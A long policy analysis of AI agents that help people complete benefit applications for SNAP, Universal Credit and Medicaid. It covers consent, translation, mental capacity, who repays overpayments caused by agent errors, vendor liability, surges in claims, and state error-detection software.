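Agents can make applying much easier for people who don't read English well. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a chat tool that about 1,000 SNAP recipients used in 2025. When one of them began replying in Haitian Creole, the tool switched languages, although Propel hadn't designed it to. But a team that had planned only for English would not have checked the translations of legal terms.

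A fluent translation can still change the meaning of a question. If an agent asks a Spanish speaker who is in her "familia", she will probably include an adult brother who shops and cooks for himself. The agent should ask whether they buy and cook food together. For the legal statement, it should use the state's translation if one exists. If not, an interpreter should be available before the person signs.

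Voice agents also make checking harder, because a listener can't look back over the answers. KFF Health News listened to sample calls from "Angelica", an AI caller that reminds members in Kern County to renew their coverage, and noticed that it sometimes paused abruptly when it and a patient talked at once. This is a nuisance on a reminder call, but if Maria said "yes, but my hours are going up" and a voice agent caught only "yes", it could record her agreement to a figure she was trying to correct.

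A voice agent should therefore read back a few important answers at a time and wait for a reply after each one. It should ask for the spoken signature last, as a separate question. An "mm-hm" in the middle of a sentence shouldn't count. Maria should get the text before she signs if her phone can show it, and a person should take over if she asks for one.

An agent might also call the state for Maria. If it says "I agree" in a synthetic voice, the state has a recording of the agent agreeing, not Maria. She has to join the call and speak for herself.

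### When the person can't decide alone

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires everyone to start by assuming that an adult can make their own decisions. The test is whether the person can make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. They must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Amir's mother, who has early dementia, might be able to agree to her daughter seeing her letters but be unable to follow a question about her savings.

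An AI agent can't easily judge whether a person understands what they are agreeing to. Contradictory answers may come from memory loss, but also from poor hearing or a confusing question. The agent should try simpler wording. If that doesn't help, it should stop and offer to connect the person with a human, rather than keep asking until it gets a usable "yes".

If a claimant can't manage a claim, DWP can authorize an appointee to make and manage it for them. The appointee might use an AI agent too, but should check and sign as the appointee, not through the claimant's login. Families who expect to need a SNAP representative should make the written appointment while the person still understands what it means.

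### Facts about other people

Maria can tell the state how her brother eats, but she can't consent for him to a vendor keeping his pay stubs. UK data protection law makes a similar distinction. It generally exempts someone who handles a relative's details for purely personal purposes, but not a company that processes them. The company must usually tell the relative that it has the information.

The simplest protection is to collect very little. To decide whether a 27-year-old brother belongs in Maria's SNAP household, the agent needs to know his age and whether they buy and prepare meals together. If he isn't part of the household, the agent should delete his pay stub and anything else about him that the form doesn't require. If he were 16 and depended on her, the state would need more information, and Maria would have to provide it even if he objected, though she should at least tell him.

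Couples on Universal Credit claim jointly, but each partner has their own online account and must accept their own claimant commitment. One partner's permission shouldn't let an agent read the other's journal or answer for them. If one partner controls the household's money, an agent with both passwords could leave the other partner with no say in the claim.

### Making a "yes" mean more

Defenders of review and consent can reply that most of these failures come from bad design. They propose several remedies, but no one appears to have tested any of them with benefits agents.

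In teach-back, a method from medicine, clinicians ask patients to explain in their own words what they have been told. Maria's agent could ask, "What are we telling the state about your brother?" If she replies that he doesn't live with her, she has misunderstood, because the form says he lives with her but eats separately. The agent should then explain it again instead of treating her answer as a failed test. One or two questions are enough, and they should cover the facts that could cost her the most. Software may accept a wrong explanation, so the vendor has to test for that too.

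A plain-language summary helps people who won't finish three screens of legal text. "If this income is too low, you may have to pay money back" is easier to act on than a paragraph about overpayments. But a summary can also make people more confident in a form they haven't checked, as the clearer display did for Grunde-McLaughlin's participants, so it should direct people to the specific answers that matter.

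A trusted second person may notice what both Maria and the agent missed. A friend who knows she babysits on Saturdays could be more useful than someone who knows the SNAP rules. Maria should choose that person herself, and the agent should ask her in private whether she wants them involved, because a relative may have a stake in the answer or pressure her. The second person can point out a problem but shouldn't be able to approve the form for her.

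Finally, the agent can leave some time between the last answer and the signature. If Maria has already filed her minimal SNAP application, waiting until the next morning doesn't change her filing date. She can check the pay figure when she is less tired and ask her brother about the meals, as long as she meets the state's deadlines. A Universal Credit claimant, who loses benefit by waiting, may reasonably prefer a ten-minute break.

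## Who pays when the application is wrong?

The agent and the person who checks its work will both miss some wrong answers. Suppose Maria signs an application that lists her pay as $1,238 a month because the agent read only her latest pay stub. The state bases her benefits on that figure for six months, until a worker compares the form with her employer's wage report.

### What Maria owes

A SNAP benefit falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar of net income, which is the income left after deductions. One of these deductions is 20 percent of gross earnings. Maria's overpayment works out as follows:

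1. The form gave her monthly pay as $1,238.40 instead of $1,651.20, which is $412.80 too low.
2. After the 20 percent deduction, her net income was $330.24 higher than the state's figure.
3. Thirty percent of that is $99.07 a month, or about $594 over six months.

Rent can make the error larger. A household can deduct housing costs that exceed half of its remaining income, up to a limit in most cases. If Maria qualifies for this deduction and stays below the limit, understating her income by $330 also makes the deduction $165 too large. Her net income is then $495 too low, and her benefit is $149 a month too high.

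Maria's debt can also be larger than the extra benefit she received. Under the eCFR rules as of August 2026, a state calculating an overpayment can't apply the 20 percent deduction to earnings the household "failed to report in a timely manner", unless the state itself caused the error. Maria reported her job on time but gave the wrong amount. *Earned Income Deduction*, a policy page from Connecticut's Department of Social Services, rules out the deduction if a household didn't report its earnings "correctly or timely", which would include her. Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Failure to Report Earned Income Budgeting* (2019) mentions only earnings that weren't reported in time, and Illinois DHS's *Earned Income Overpayment (SNAP)* mentions only an unreported change, so she would have a better argument for the deduction in those two states.

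| Maria's debt after six months | 20 percent deduction allowed | Deduction refused |
|---|---|---|
| No shelter deduction | $594 | $743 |
| Shelter deduction below the limit | $892 | $1,115 |

Where the state refuses the deduction, Maria repays a quarter more than the mistake gave her.

### Who has to repay

Every adult who belonged to the household at the time owes the debt. The federal statute (published on govinfo) makes them "jointly and severally liable", so the state can demand the full amount from any one of them. Maria is the only adult on her case. If her brother is 27 and the state decides that they customarily ate together, it might try to collect from him too. Connecticut DSS's *Claims Establishment*, however, refers to adult members of the group receiving SNAP, which may exclude him because he was never on the case.

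The federal rule also holds liable "a person connected to the household, such as an authorized representative," who causes an overpayment. Propel is partly right that representatives bear the legal risk. The representative can owe the money, but the household owes it too, and the state can easily collect from the household by reducing next month's benefit.

The same wording might apply to a vendor whose software ignored three of Maria's pay stubs. A state could argue that the vendor was connected to her household and caused the overpayment. The vendor would reply that selling someone a service is a much looser connection than representing them. Connecticut's other example, the sponsor of a noncitizen, also has a formal relationship with the person. The rule doesn't mention software companies, so Maria shouldn't rely on it to hold the vendor responsible.

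For an honest mistake, the state can deduct $10 or 10 percent from the monthly benefit, whichever is greater. If Maria's correct benefit is $200, she loses $20 a month. A debt of $594 would take 30 months to clear, and $743 would take 38. A state may reduce a claim if the household's finances mean it won't repay the debt within three years, so Maria should ask for a reduction, especially if she owes $743.

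If Maria leaves SNAP and falls behind on repayments, the state must refer the debt to the US Treasury once it is 180 days overdue. The Treasury can then collect it from federal payments due to her, such as a tax refund. Under the standard federal policy, states may ignore debts of $125 or less, but usually not while the household still receives SNAP, so a $99 error in a single month could lead to a claim against her.

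### Repayment and fraud are separate questions

SNAP rules classify an overpayment as an intentional violation, an inadvertent household error or an agency error. They have no separate category for software mistakes, so the state would normally treat an AI agent's misreading as Maria's inadvertent error. She would have to repay the money but wouldn't be banned from the program.

To ban a recipient from benefits, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she intended to mislead it. A third violation means a permanent ban. If the state suspects fraud but doesn't pursue the case, it must still collect the overpayment as an inadvertent error.

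A ticked box is weak evidence of intent. Even if Maria ticked it herself, it shows that she took responsibility for the answers, not that she knew the pay figure was wrong. She may never have seen the figure, seen it without noticing the error, or noticed and kept quiet. Only the last is fraud, and the ticked box doesn't show which of the three happened.

A SNAP hearing record from Connecticut DSS shows how such answers become evidence. A woman wrote that she made about $100 a week doing hair, "which is about 400 a month", but the department counted $430 because it multiplies weekly pay by 4.3. She later answered "No" on an online report that asked whether her household's earnings had changed by more than a set amount, and the hearing official listed that answer among the facts. If an agent had chosen "No" because it had no information about a change, the form would have looked the same.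 A person in that position would need the vendor's record to show who supplied the answer.

An agent could do further damage after the state makes an accusation. States may let the accused person waive the right to a disqualification hearing, and anyone who signs the waiver faces the same ban as someone who loses the hearing. An agent might treat the waiver as a routine form. It should never complete one, and it should tell Maria to get legal advice before she replies. The state must give her at least 30 days' notice of the hearing, and she may refuse to answer questions there. If she doesn't attend, the official can decide the case without her.

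Maria should also check which kind of error the state lists in its letter. States keep 35 percent of what they collect for intentional violations, 20 percent for household errors and nothing for their own errors. On a debt of $594, that comes to $208, $119 or zero. These rates give the state no financial reason to blame itself, though they don't show that workers choose the label for the money. In the letter, the state must explain how it calculated the claim and offer her the chance to inspect the records. If a hearing hasn't already set the amount, she has the usual 90 days to request one.

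### When an agency can forgive the debt

Social Security has a more forgiving rule for retirement and disability benefits. The Social Security Administration (SSA) can't recover an overpayment from someone who was "without fault" if repayment would deprive them of money for ordinary living expenses or would be unfair for other reasons. To decide fault, SSA considers whether the person knew, or should have known, that a statement or payment was wrong. It takes into account their age, health, education and command of English.

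If SNAP had the same test, Maria could argue that she reasonably relied on the agent. Her case would be strong if the agent had shown her only a finished form. It would be weaker if the screen had listed three unused pay stubs and she had pressed "approve" anyway. So a good review screen helps her avoid the mistake, but also makes it harder for her to claim afterward that she couldn't have known.

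SNAP has no such test for individual households. The statute lets the Secretary of Agriculture waive claims when this would serve the program's purposes, and delegate that power to states. But under the regulation, reducing a claim depends on whether the household can pay, so an applicant who did everything right is treated the same as a careless one.

Universal Credit is stricter still, because DWP may recover any overpayment, including one its own staff caused. It can waive the debt, but normally does so only in exceptional cases, such as when repayment would seriously harm the claimant's health or welfare. Fault matters mainly for penalties. DWP can add a £50 civil penalty if a claimant negligently gave wrong information and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. Whether it is negligent to trust an AI agent's entry probably depends on what the claimant could see and how clearly the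 vendor had warned them to check.

### What Maria could claim from the vendor

To recover anything from the vendor, Maria has to show what she lost. That is hard because she received $594 too much and has to give it back, so on paper she ends up where an accurate application would have left her. The vendor could argue that it owes her only the extra $149 she repays if the state refuses the deduction, plus any collection fees. Maria would answer that she has already spent the money on food and would have budgeted differently if she had known. That hardship is real, but a court may not treat it as a loss the vendor has to compensate.

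The opposite mistake would give Maria a clearer claim, because the vendor's software would have cost her food assistance she was due. If the agent had read only the pay stub for her 30-hour week, it would have put her pay at $2,064 a month, which is $412.80 too high. She would receive about $99 a month too little, or $594 over six months. States generally restore lost benefits when the state caused the error, and usually only for the 12 months before someone reported or discovered it. They don't have to restore benefits lost through an applicant's own mistake.

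**Terms of service.** In their terms, consumer AI companies commonly limit what they will pay and tell users to check the output. If the limit were the amount Maria had paid over six months at $20 a month, she could recover at most $120. If the agent were free, she might recover nothing. Many US contracts also require private arbitration and bar group lawsuits, and few people would start a case alone over $149. The same fault would cost 10,000 customers a total of $1.49 million, which is a good reason for a regulator to act for all of them.

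**Negligence.** Maria would have to prove that the vendor owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused her loss. Many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, with exceptions for some professional services and advice. English courts often ask whether the company took on responsibility for the task. A vendor that advertises "we'll handle your SNAP application" would find it harder to deny taking on that responsibility than the maker of a general-purpose assistant would. In either country, the vendor would point to Maria's signature and argue that she should have caught the mistake.

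**Consumer law** may help more. In the UK, a trader that provides a service to a consumer under a contract must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms. It is less clear whether this helps people who use a free tool.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A vendor that promised accurate benefit applications without measuring its error rate could face a similar case. But Maria can't sue under the FTC Act herself and would have to rely on her state's consumer law.

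Under agency law, a person who has an agent act for them is usually bound by what the agent does within its authority, and the agent owes them a duty of care. Software can't owe anyone a duty, so the question is who is legally responsible for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

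That reasoning would help Maria against the vendor, because the vendor built and runs the agent. It would also help the state against Maria, because she used the agent to apply in her name. She could therefore have to pay the state first and then pursue the vendor for reimbursement.

### Lessons from tax software

Taxpayers have been blaming software for their mistakes for decades, mostly without success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court said that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". The court was more lenient in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), in which a man had made an isolated data-entry mistake while using tax software. It cancelled his penalty because he had made an honest effort to get his return right, but he still owed the tax.

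These cases distinguish repayment from punishment, as SNAP does. They are a weaker guide to who should be responsible for the mistake, because the taxpayers entered the information themselves, while Maria gave her agent all four stubs and the agent chose which one to use.

Tax software also offers a possible model for compensation. Some makers guarantee to pay the penalties and interest caused by a calculation error, but not the tax itself. A similar guarantee for benefits could cover the extra $149 and any fees, while Maria would repay the $594 that wasn't due. It would need to cover mistakes in the agent's choice of documents as well as in its arithmetic.

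### The new EU rules on defective products

Under product liability, an injured person would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this approach to software that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a vendor couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its agent isn't a product.

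But the directive doesn't cover an ordinary benefits debt. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), covered death and personal injury, property damage, and loss or corruption of data. The final directive covers the same broad kinds of harm, and its recitals exclude purely financial loss as a ground for liability. An EU resident in Maria's position couldn't use it to recover a $594 debt or the same amount in missing benefits.

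The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive might apply in a few cases, such as when an agent deletes someone's only copies of their pay records or when the loss of income leads to a medically recognized psychological illness. The person would still have to link the harm to a defect in the software. For purely financial loss, they would need to rely on national contract, consumer or negligence law. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

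### The agency's share

Maria may have a good argument that the state caused part of the overpayment. It had to verify her income, and her pay plainly varied from week to week. If a worker accepted a single stub without asking for the others, she could ask the state at a hearing to classify the claim as an agency error. With that classification, the state would have to allow the 20 percent deduction, which could reduce the debt from $743 to $594. She would still have to repay the debt, because households must repay overpayments even when the agency caused them.

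A misleading form could support the same argument. Suppose the website asks for "current weekly pay" and doesn't explain how to report uneven hours. A person or an agent that enters the latest week's pay has answered the question as written. Maria should keep a copy of the page as she saw it, because the state may change the wording before anyone notices the error.

California has gone further to protect people from the agency's mistakes. A legal settlement there limited collection of these overpayments to 36 months, according to a letter from the California Department of Social Services. In the letter, the department criticizes counties that got around the limit by splitting one debt into several. In its example, a county split a $1,080 overpayment into three claims of $360 and planned to collect them over three successive periods. The letter uses the benefit's old name, "food stamps", so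 the limit may have changed since.

Federal law has a remedy for errors that affect many people. If a state overpays a substantial number of households because of a major systemic error, the Secretary of Agriculture may stop it from recovering the money from some or all of them. The Secretary then charges the state for the full overpayment. This remedy would also suit vendors' mistakes. If one version of a model skipped older pay stubs in 10,000 applications, billing the vendor once would make more sense than pursuing 10,000 families. The current rule covers only state errors, so Congress would have to extend it to vendors.

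States now also have a financial reason to care about software errors. Propel reports that under H.R.1, a federal law passed in 2025, almost half of states may have to pay $100 million or more toward benefits. The payments are due to start in federal fiscal year 2028 and depend largely on how often a state pays the wrong amount, including when the household made the mistake. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe $100 million if its error rate put it in the lowest paying band, where states cover 5 percent of benefits. If many applicants used the same faulty agent, both they and the state could lose money while the vendor paid nothing.

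The EU's AI Act regulates AI used by agencies much more closely than AI used by applicants. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, don't apply yet. An agent that helps a claimant complete a form probably isn't high-risk under this rule, because it isn't making the authority's assessment. An agent that an agency provides to claimants might be, if it also judges whether they qualify. The act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't create a scheme to compensate claimants.

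### Dividing the loss

A simple rule that the vendor must pay every debt its agent causes could encourage customers to stay silent about errors in their favor. Maria might notice that the application understated her income and say nothing, knowing that she could keep the extra benefit while the vendor repaid the state. Dishonest customers might look for agents that tend to understate income.

A better rule would assign the debt according to what each side knew. The vendor should always pay the extra costs of its mistakes, such as the lost deduction. It should also pay the debt itself if it had the right documents and never showed Maria that it had ignored them. If it clearly showed her the unused stubs and she approved the figure anyway, she should repay the benefit she wasn't due. The vendor's record would have to show which happened. The state could still collect from Maria under current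 law, so the vendor should pay her promptly instead of waiting for her to sue.

Hijacked agents need a different rule, because Maria and the vendor may not have intended or noticed what the agent did. If an attacker uses her agent to file a false income figure, she did not intend fraud, but her household may still owe the overpayment. If the attacker gets her SNAP card, the state must cover benefits stolen after she reports it missing, and she may have to bear any earlier losses. US law limits a bank customer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but that protection does not cover SNAP cards.

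Of the five views, only the one that holds the filer responsible for the application is mainly about who pays. The other columns in the table below are inferred from who makes the decision under each view. Maria appears in most cells because checks and permissions can reduce mistakes without changing who pays for the rest.

| Source of the error | Now | Applicant checks and signs | Helper checks | Filer answers | Limited permission | Agency does more |
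|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant forgets cash from babysitting | Maria | Maria | Maria | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Agent uses one of four pay stubs | Maria; her claim against the vendor is uncertain | Maria | Maria, unless the helper's employer agrees to pay | Vendor | Maria, since the mandate allowed the draft | Agency, if it supplied the agent and accepts the cost; otherwise Maria |
| Helper misjudges who is in the household | Maria; a formal representative may also owe | Maria | Maria, unless the helper's employer agrees to pay | Helper's organization, if it prepared the application | Maria | Maria |
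| Agency miscalculates the benefit | Maria, unless the agency reduces or waives the debt | Maria | Maria | Maria | Maria | Agency, if it gives up recovering its own mistakes |
| Attacker hijacks the agent | Mostly Maria | Maria | Maria | Vendor, if its security was careless | Agency, if it let through an act the mandate ruled out | Agency, if it supplied the agent and accepts the cost; otherwise Maria |

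## Do stronger controls keep eligible people out?

A check that stopped Maria from signing for $1,238 a month would have spared her a $594 debt, but it might have made someone else give up on applying. Suppose a state adds the check to the applications of 10,000 eligible households and prevents a $594 debt for 200 of them, saving $118,800 in total. If the check leads 100 other households to abandon applications worth $200 a month each, they lose $120,000 over the same six months. At those amounts, the check has to prevent slightly more than two debts for every household that gives up, just to break even.

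Even this comparison makes the check look better than it is. Maria can repay her debt in small installments, whereas a family that gives up gets nothing. The state also knows about Maria's debt because it has to calculate it, but it has no record of what the other family would have received.

### Losing benefits over paperwork

National data are better for Medicaid. In CMS's *March 2026* (2026), a monthly snapshot that also covers the related children's program, 6.2 million people were due for renewal. States renewed 68 percent and ended coverage for 20 percent, and the rest were still waiting at the end of the month. Most of those who lost coverage, about 930,000 people or 15 percent of everyone due, lost it for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. The procedural rate ranged from 1 percent to 43 percent across states.

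States renewed coverage for 48 percent of people using data they already held, which left the other 52 percent at risk of losing it. About 29 percent of that group lost coverage over paperwork, and these are the people an agent could help most. The *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* from KFF, a US health policy research organization, notes that many people who lose coverage this way may still be eligible. These figures don't show how many, because the state never finished checking whether they were eligible. Some had probably found other insurance and ignored the letter.

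The earlier figure of one SNAP applicant in three covers only new applications, but people who already receive benefits also lose them over paperwork. The Louisiana Department of Health's *SNAP* tables list 94,746 cases that closed between August and November 2025, 75 percent of them for procedural reasons. In November, 9,220 households lost benefits because they hadn't completed a periodic report, compared with 837 whose income was too high. Louisiana may not be typical, and some of those households may have stopped replying because they knew they no longer qualified.

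*SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) finds the same pattern more widely. Most exits from SNAP came when a renewal or an interim report was due. About one in five households that lost benefits and later returned had changed address, so they may never have received the notice. People with interviews later in the month failed to renew more often, since they had less time to send documents or reschedule. An agent that noticed a missing letter and got Maria an early interview would probably help her more than one that filled in the form faster.

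An agent can't attend the interview for an applicant. New York City's *Case Rejections by Limited English Proficiency* lists 27,312 SNAP cases rejected in the last quarter of 2025 because the applicant hadn't kept or completed an interview, up from 17,074 in the previous quarter. The tables don't explain the increase. If agents help more people file without also getting them to the interview, the number of these rejections will grow.

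### Twice the renewals from January 2027

*Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of state officials about the changes that begin in January 2027. In 40 states and the District of Columbia, adults who have Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion will have to renew every six months and meet work requirements unless they are exempt. Georgia and Wisconsin must also introduce work requirements.

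If 15 percent of people lost coverage over paperwork at each renewal, renewing twice a year instead of once would raise the yearly loss from 15 to about 28 percent. The true figure for these adults may be quite different, because the 15 percent comes from all kinds of enrollees and some people who drop out return. Still, people who now have to return twice as many forms and also prove their working hours have a stronger reason to hand the paperwork to software.

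The work rules also create new ways for an agent to make mistakes. Parents in the expansion group must meet the rules once their children are 14 or older. If that applies to Maria, she needs to work 80 hours a month. Her four pay stubs average 24 hours a week, or about 103 a month, but an agent that read only the latest stub would calculate 77 and might tell her, or the state, that she had failed. She would pass with either figure, because the law also accepts a monthly income of $580, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage.

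Brooks and colleagues report that fifteen states use income verified by SNAP to enroll people in Medicaid or renew their coverage. In those states, a correct pay figure on Maria's SNAP application could save her from filling out a second form, but an error the worker missed could affect both programs. The law that made these changes also delayed several protections for ten years, including one that would have given every applicant at least 15 days to answer a request for information.

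### Surges in claims

Agencies have their own reason to resist AI agents, because making it easier to apply may bring in more applications than staff can handle. Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs of this in 12 countries. They used a language model to search 13 areas of government for services that might be affected. The search produced 2,288 candidates, which they narrowed to 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Nine of the cases concern benefits and social protection.

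The study included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of applying, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement that blamed AI. Government officials made that statement in 58 cases, and in the other 26 it came only from outsiders, such as news outlets or legal publications. Officials can be wrong about why their workload has grown, and only 25 cases have figures for volume over time. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The study supports the claim that officials in many places believe AI is adding to their work, but the researchers say it can't show how much AI has added.

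In 87 percent of the cases officials have noticed, people used a language model to produce text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people have sent AI-generated medical certificates with claims for disability benefit.

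Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of surges from agents that navigate government websites by themselves. This may partly reflect how they found their cases, because officials can notice strange prose but can't tell from ticked boxes that an agent filled in a form. Loosemore expects such surges within a couple of years. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, he describes asking an agent whether his council tax band was fair compared with his neighbors'. It told him the band was higher and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, so his belief that it would have written and submitted an appeal is untested. He also mentions a rise of more than 60 percent in benefit appeals since 2022, but doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

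### Which services are exposed

Schmitz and colleagues provide a matrix for assessing a service's risk from a surge before one happens. The likelihood of a surge depends on how capable and affordable agents are, how easily they can use the service's website, how much the effort of claiming has deterred people so far, and what a successful claim is worth. Its severity depends on spare capacity, legal duties to process each request, and whether the budget relies on many eligible people not claiming. The matrix comes largely from theory and past surges, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

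SNAP has several of the risk factors. The money matters to people, the paperwork deters many of them, and the state must decide most cases within 30 days. But each household usually has only one application at a time, the form is mostly short fields, and someone has to attend an interview, so a surge in applications would probably lengthen the interview queue first. Extra eligible applicants would also cost money, but the program is meant to serve them.

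Fees, in-person appointments and limits on requests are the quickest ways to reduce demand, and they have worked in earlier surges. They also deter poorer people and those less comfortable online. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, so a benefits agency would be more likely to add an identity check or close an online channel. Among the study's cases, governments had already added some kind of friction in 14, introduced AI tools in 21, and made small changes to the service in 13.

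The researchers would rather see governments prepare by auditing exposed services, clarifying which responses are legal, and building digital identity into the services most at risk. Digital identity would let a state fill in details it already has and limit repeat claims. But it can also be a barrier, and the study lists identity checks as a form of friction. A person without a smartphone or current identity document would need another way to prove who they are.

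Doing nothing can also harm applicants. The most capable agents are paid services. If these agents lengthen the queue, people who can't afford one will wait longer and still have to do their own paperwork.

### What a state may do with an AI-assisted application

Suppose Maria's agent declares itself, so that the state knows software helped to prepare her form. The state has five options.

| Response | Possible benefit | How it could hurt an eligible applicant |
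|---|---|---|
| Treat it like any other case | No extra burden | A faulty agent may go unnoticed |
| Label it | The state can trace errors to a particular agent | Staff may read the label as a warning |
| Send it to a separate queue | Workers learn the common mistakes | A slow queue delays the decision |
| Demand more proof | The state may find the missing pay stubs | More documents mean more missed deadlines |
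| Block the agent | The website stays available to others | The applicant may lose her filing date |

Blocking an application because an AI agent submitted it is the easiest control to rule out, since a SNAP office has to accept any form that meets the legal minimum. A state may still need to slow down software that overloads its website.

A state needs a reason connected to the facts of a case to ask for extra proof. Under federal SNAP rules, information is questionable if it conflicts with something the household has said or the state already knows. Four pay stubs that don't match the income on the form meet that test, but a "prepared with AI" label doesn't. The White House framework against burdening lawful AI use also supports not asking for extra proof because of such a label, but it is not a SNAP regulation, so Maria would do better to rely on the SNAP rule.

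A state's website terms may also prohibit automated access or shared passwords, so Maria's vendor should check them before she shares her login. If the state finds a violation, it could reasonably block the agent's access, but it shouldn't discard an application that Maria signed.

Labelling is worth trying if the state uses it to judge agents instead of applicants. The label could go to a small evaluation team and be hidden from the eligibility worker. Because people with complicated households may be more likely to use an agent, the team would compare labelled cases with similar unlabelled ones. If 10 percent of ordinary applicants and 15 percent of agent users lost benefits over paperwork, the team would need about 700 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large state could collect that many quickly if vendors declared their agents.

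### Labels next to error-detection software

States will be tempted to use the label for other purposes because they are under financial pressure to find errors. According to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), H.R.1 requires states with error rates of 6 percent or more to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, depending on the rate, although some states with the highest rates get a delay. At its rate of 9.89 percent, Michigan would owe about $300 million in the first year, or half that if its rate were just under 8 percent.

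The error rate counts benefits that are too high or too low, but not benefits wrongly denied to eligible families. A separate measure covers those denials and carries no comparable penalty. For fiscal year 2024, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table lists this second rate as 18.4 percent in Idaho, 49.8 percent in Michigan and 82.3 percent in Georgia. It also includes faults such as defective notices, so Georgia's figure doesn't mean that the state wrongly refused four out of five people. But a state can lower the error rate that costs it money by demanding more proof, even as the second rate rises.

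Several states have bought AI to help find payment errors. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake's Newsweek article drawing on reporting by Proof News, describes a Michigan system that looks for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. In three months, it completed 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $8.60 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS. SAS says the system helped workers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and Nevada says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has approved $4 million for similar technology.

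Michigan hasn't disclosed how often its system flags a correct case, which makes the savings hard to interpret. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, ten contain an error. If the software flags eight of those ten and a fifth of the 90 correct cases, a worker has 26 flags to investigate, 18 of them false. Each false flag could lead to a letter, a deadline and another chance of a procedural denial.

Maria is a likely candidate for a false flag because her pay changes every week. People who apply in a second language may be too. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the civil liberties group has asked the state whether its system makes more mistakes on their applications. If the software learned that cases labelled as involving an agent had more errors, it could start flagging Maria just for using one, so the state should keep the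 label out of the system's data. Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal year 2023, so scrutinizing applicants' software would miss much of the problem.

States say that workers still make the decisions, but Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. A human decision protects Maria only if the worker has time to look into the flag, and Congress has just cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from half to a quarter. Maria should at least receive the specific reason for the flag, such as "your February 26 pay stub shows fewer hours than the others". Her agent could then use its saved calculation to answer the question in a minute.

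### When the website goes down

Strong controls on a website do little to help claimants who can't open it. DWP took its Universal Credit portal and several others offline on November 26, 2026, after detecting a cyberattack. DWP (2026) first advised people to try again later. Universal Credit came back on December 2, but *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*, by the UK radio station LBC, reported that new claimants still had to verify their identity by telephone or in person. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reported that the portals for those two services came back about a week after the attack.

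Regular payments continued throughout the outage, but everything else depended on the other routes. Suppose Amir has started some self-employed work and his agent reports his earnings each month. The agent could do nothing during the outage, but Amir could report his earnings by telephone or at a Jobcentre, DWP's local office. To do that, he would need to know that the agent's report hadn't gone through, and he would need the figures in a form he could read out. If the agent kept retrying without telling him, he would be worse off than if he had no agent.

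Telephone support is limited too. DWP asked people to call only if their problem was urgent, and its helplines stayed closed over the weekend. About 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit in August. If one in 100 had called on the same day, DWP would have received about 84,000 calls.

Backdating protects people who can wait for payment. Without it, someone who tried to claim Universal Credit on November 26 and succeeded on December 2 would lose six days of benefit. DWP promised to backdate delayed claims "where appropriate", so a claimant may have to argue for it. They should keep proof of the first attempt, such as an agent's record of the failed page and the time.

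DWP also promised not to sanction people who missed an appointment or couldn't update their details because of the attack. Without that promise, Amir might have lost money for breaking his claimant commitment when he had no way to meet it. While services were down, DWP warned people to expect scams and said it would never ask for personal or financial information by text or email. An agent that reads Amir's messages must not answer any that ask for this information.

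These protections covered a failure at DWP. If the vendor's servers had failed instead, the portal would still have been open, and a missed report would have looked like Amir's own mistake. If its service is down, the vendor should warn him well before a deadline and send him the unfinished work. He also needs his own login and the phone number for his benefit, both stored outside the agent.
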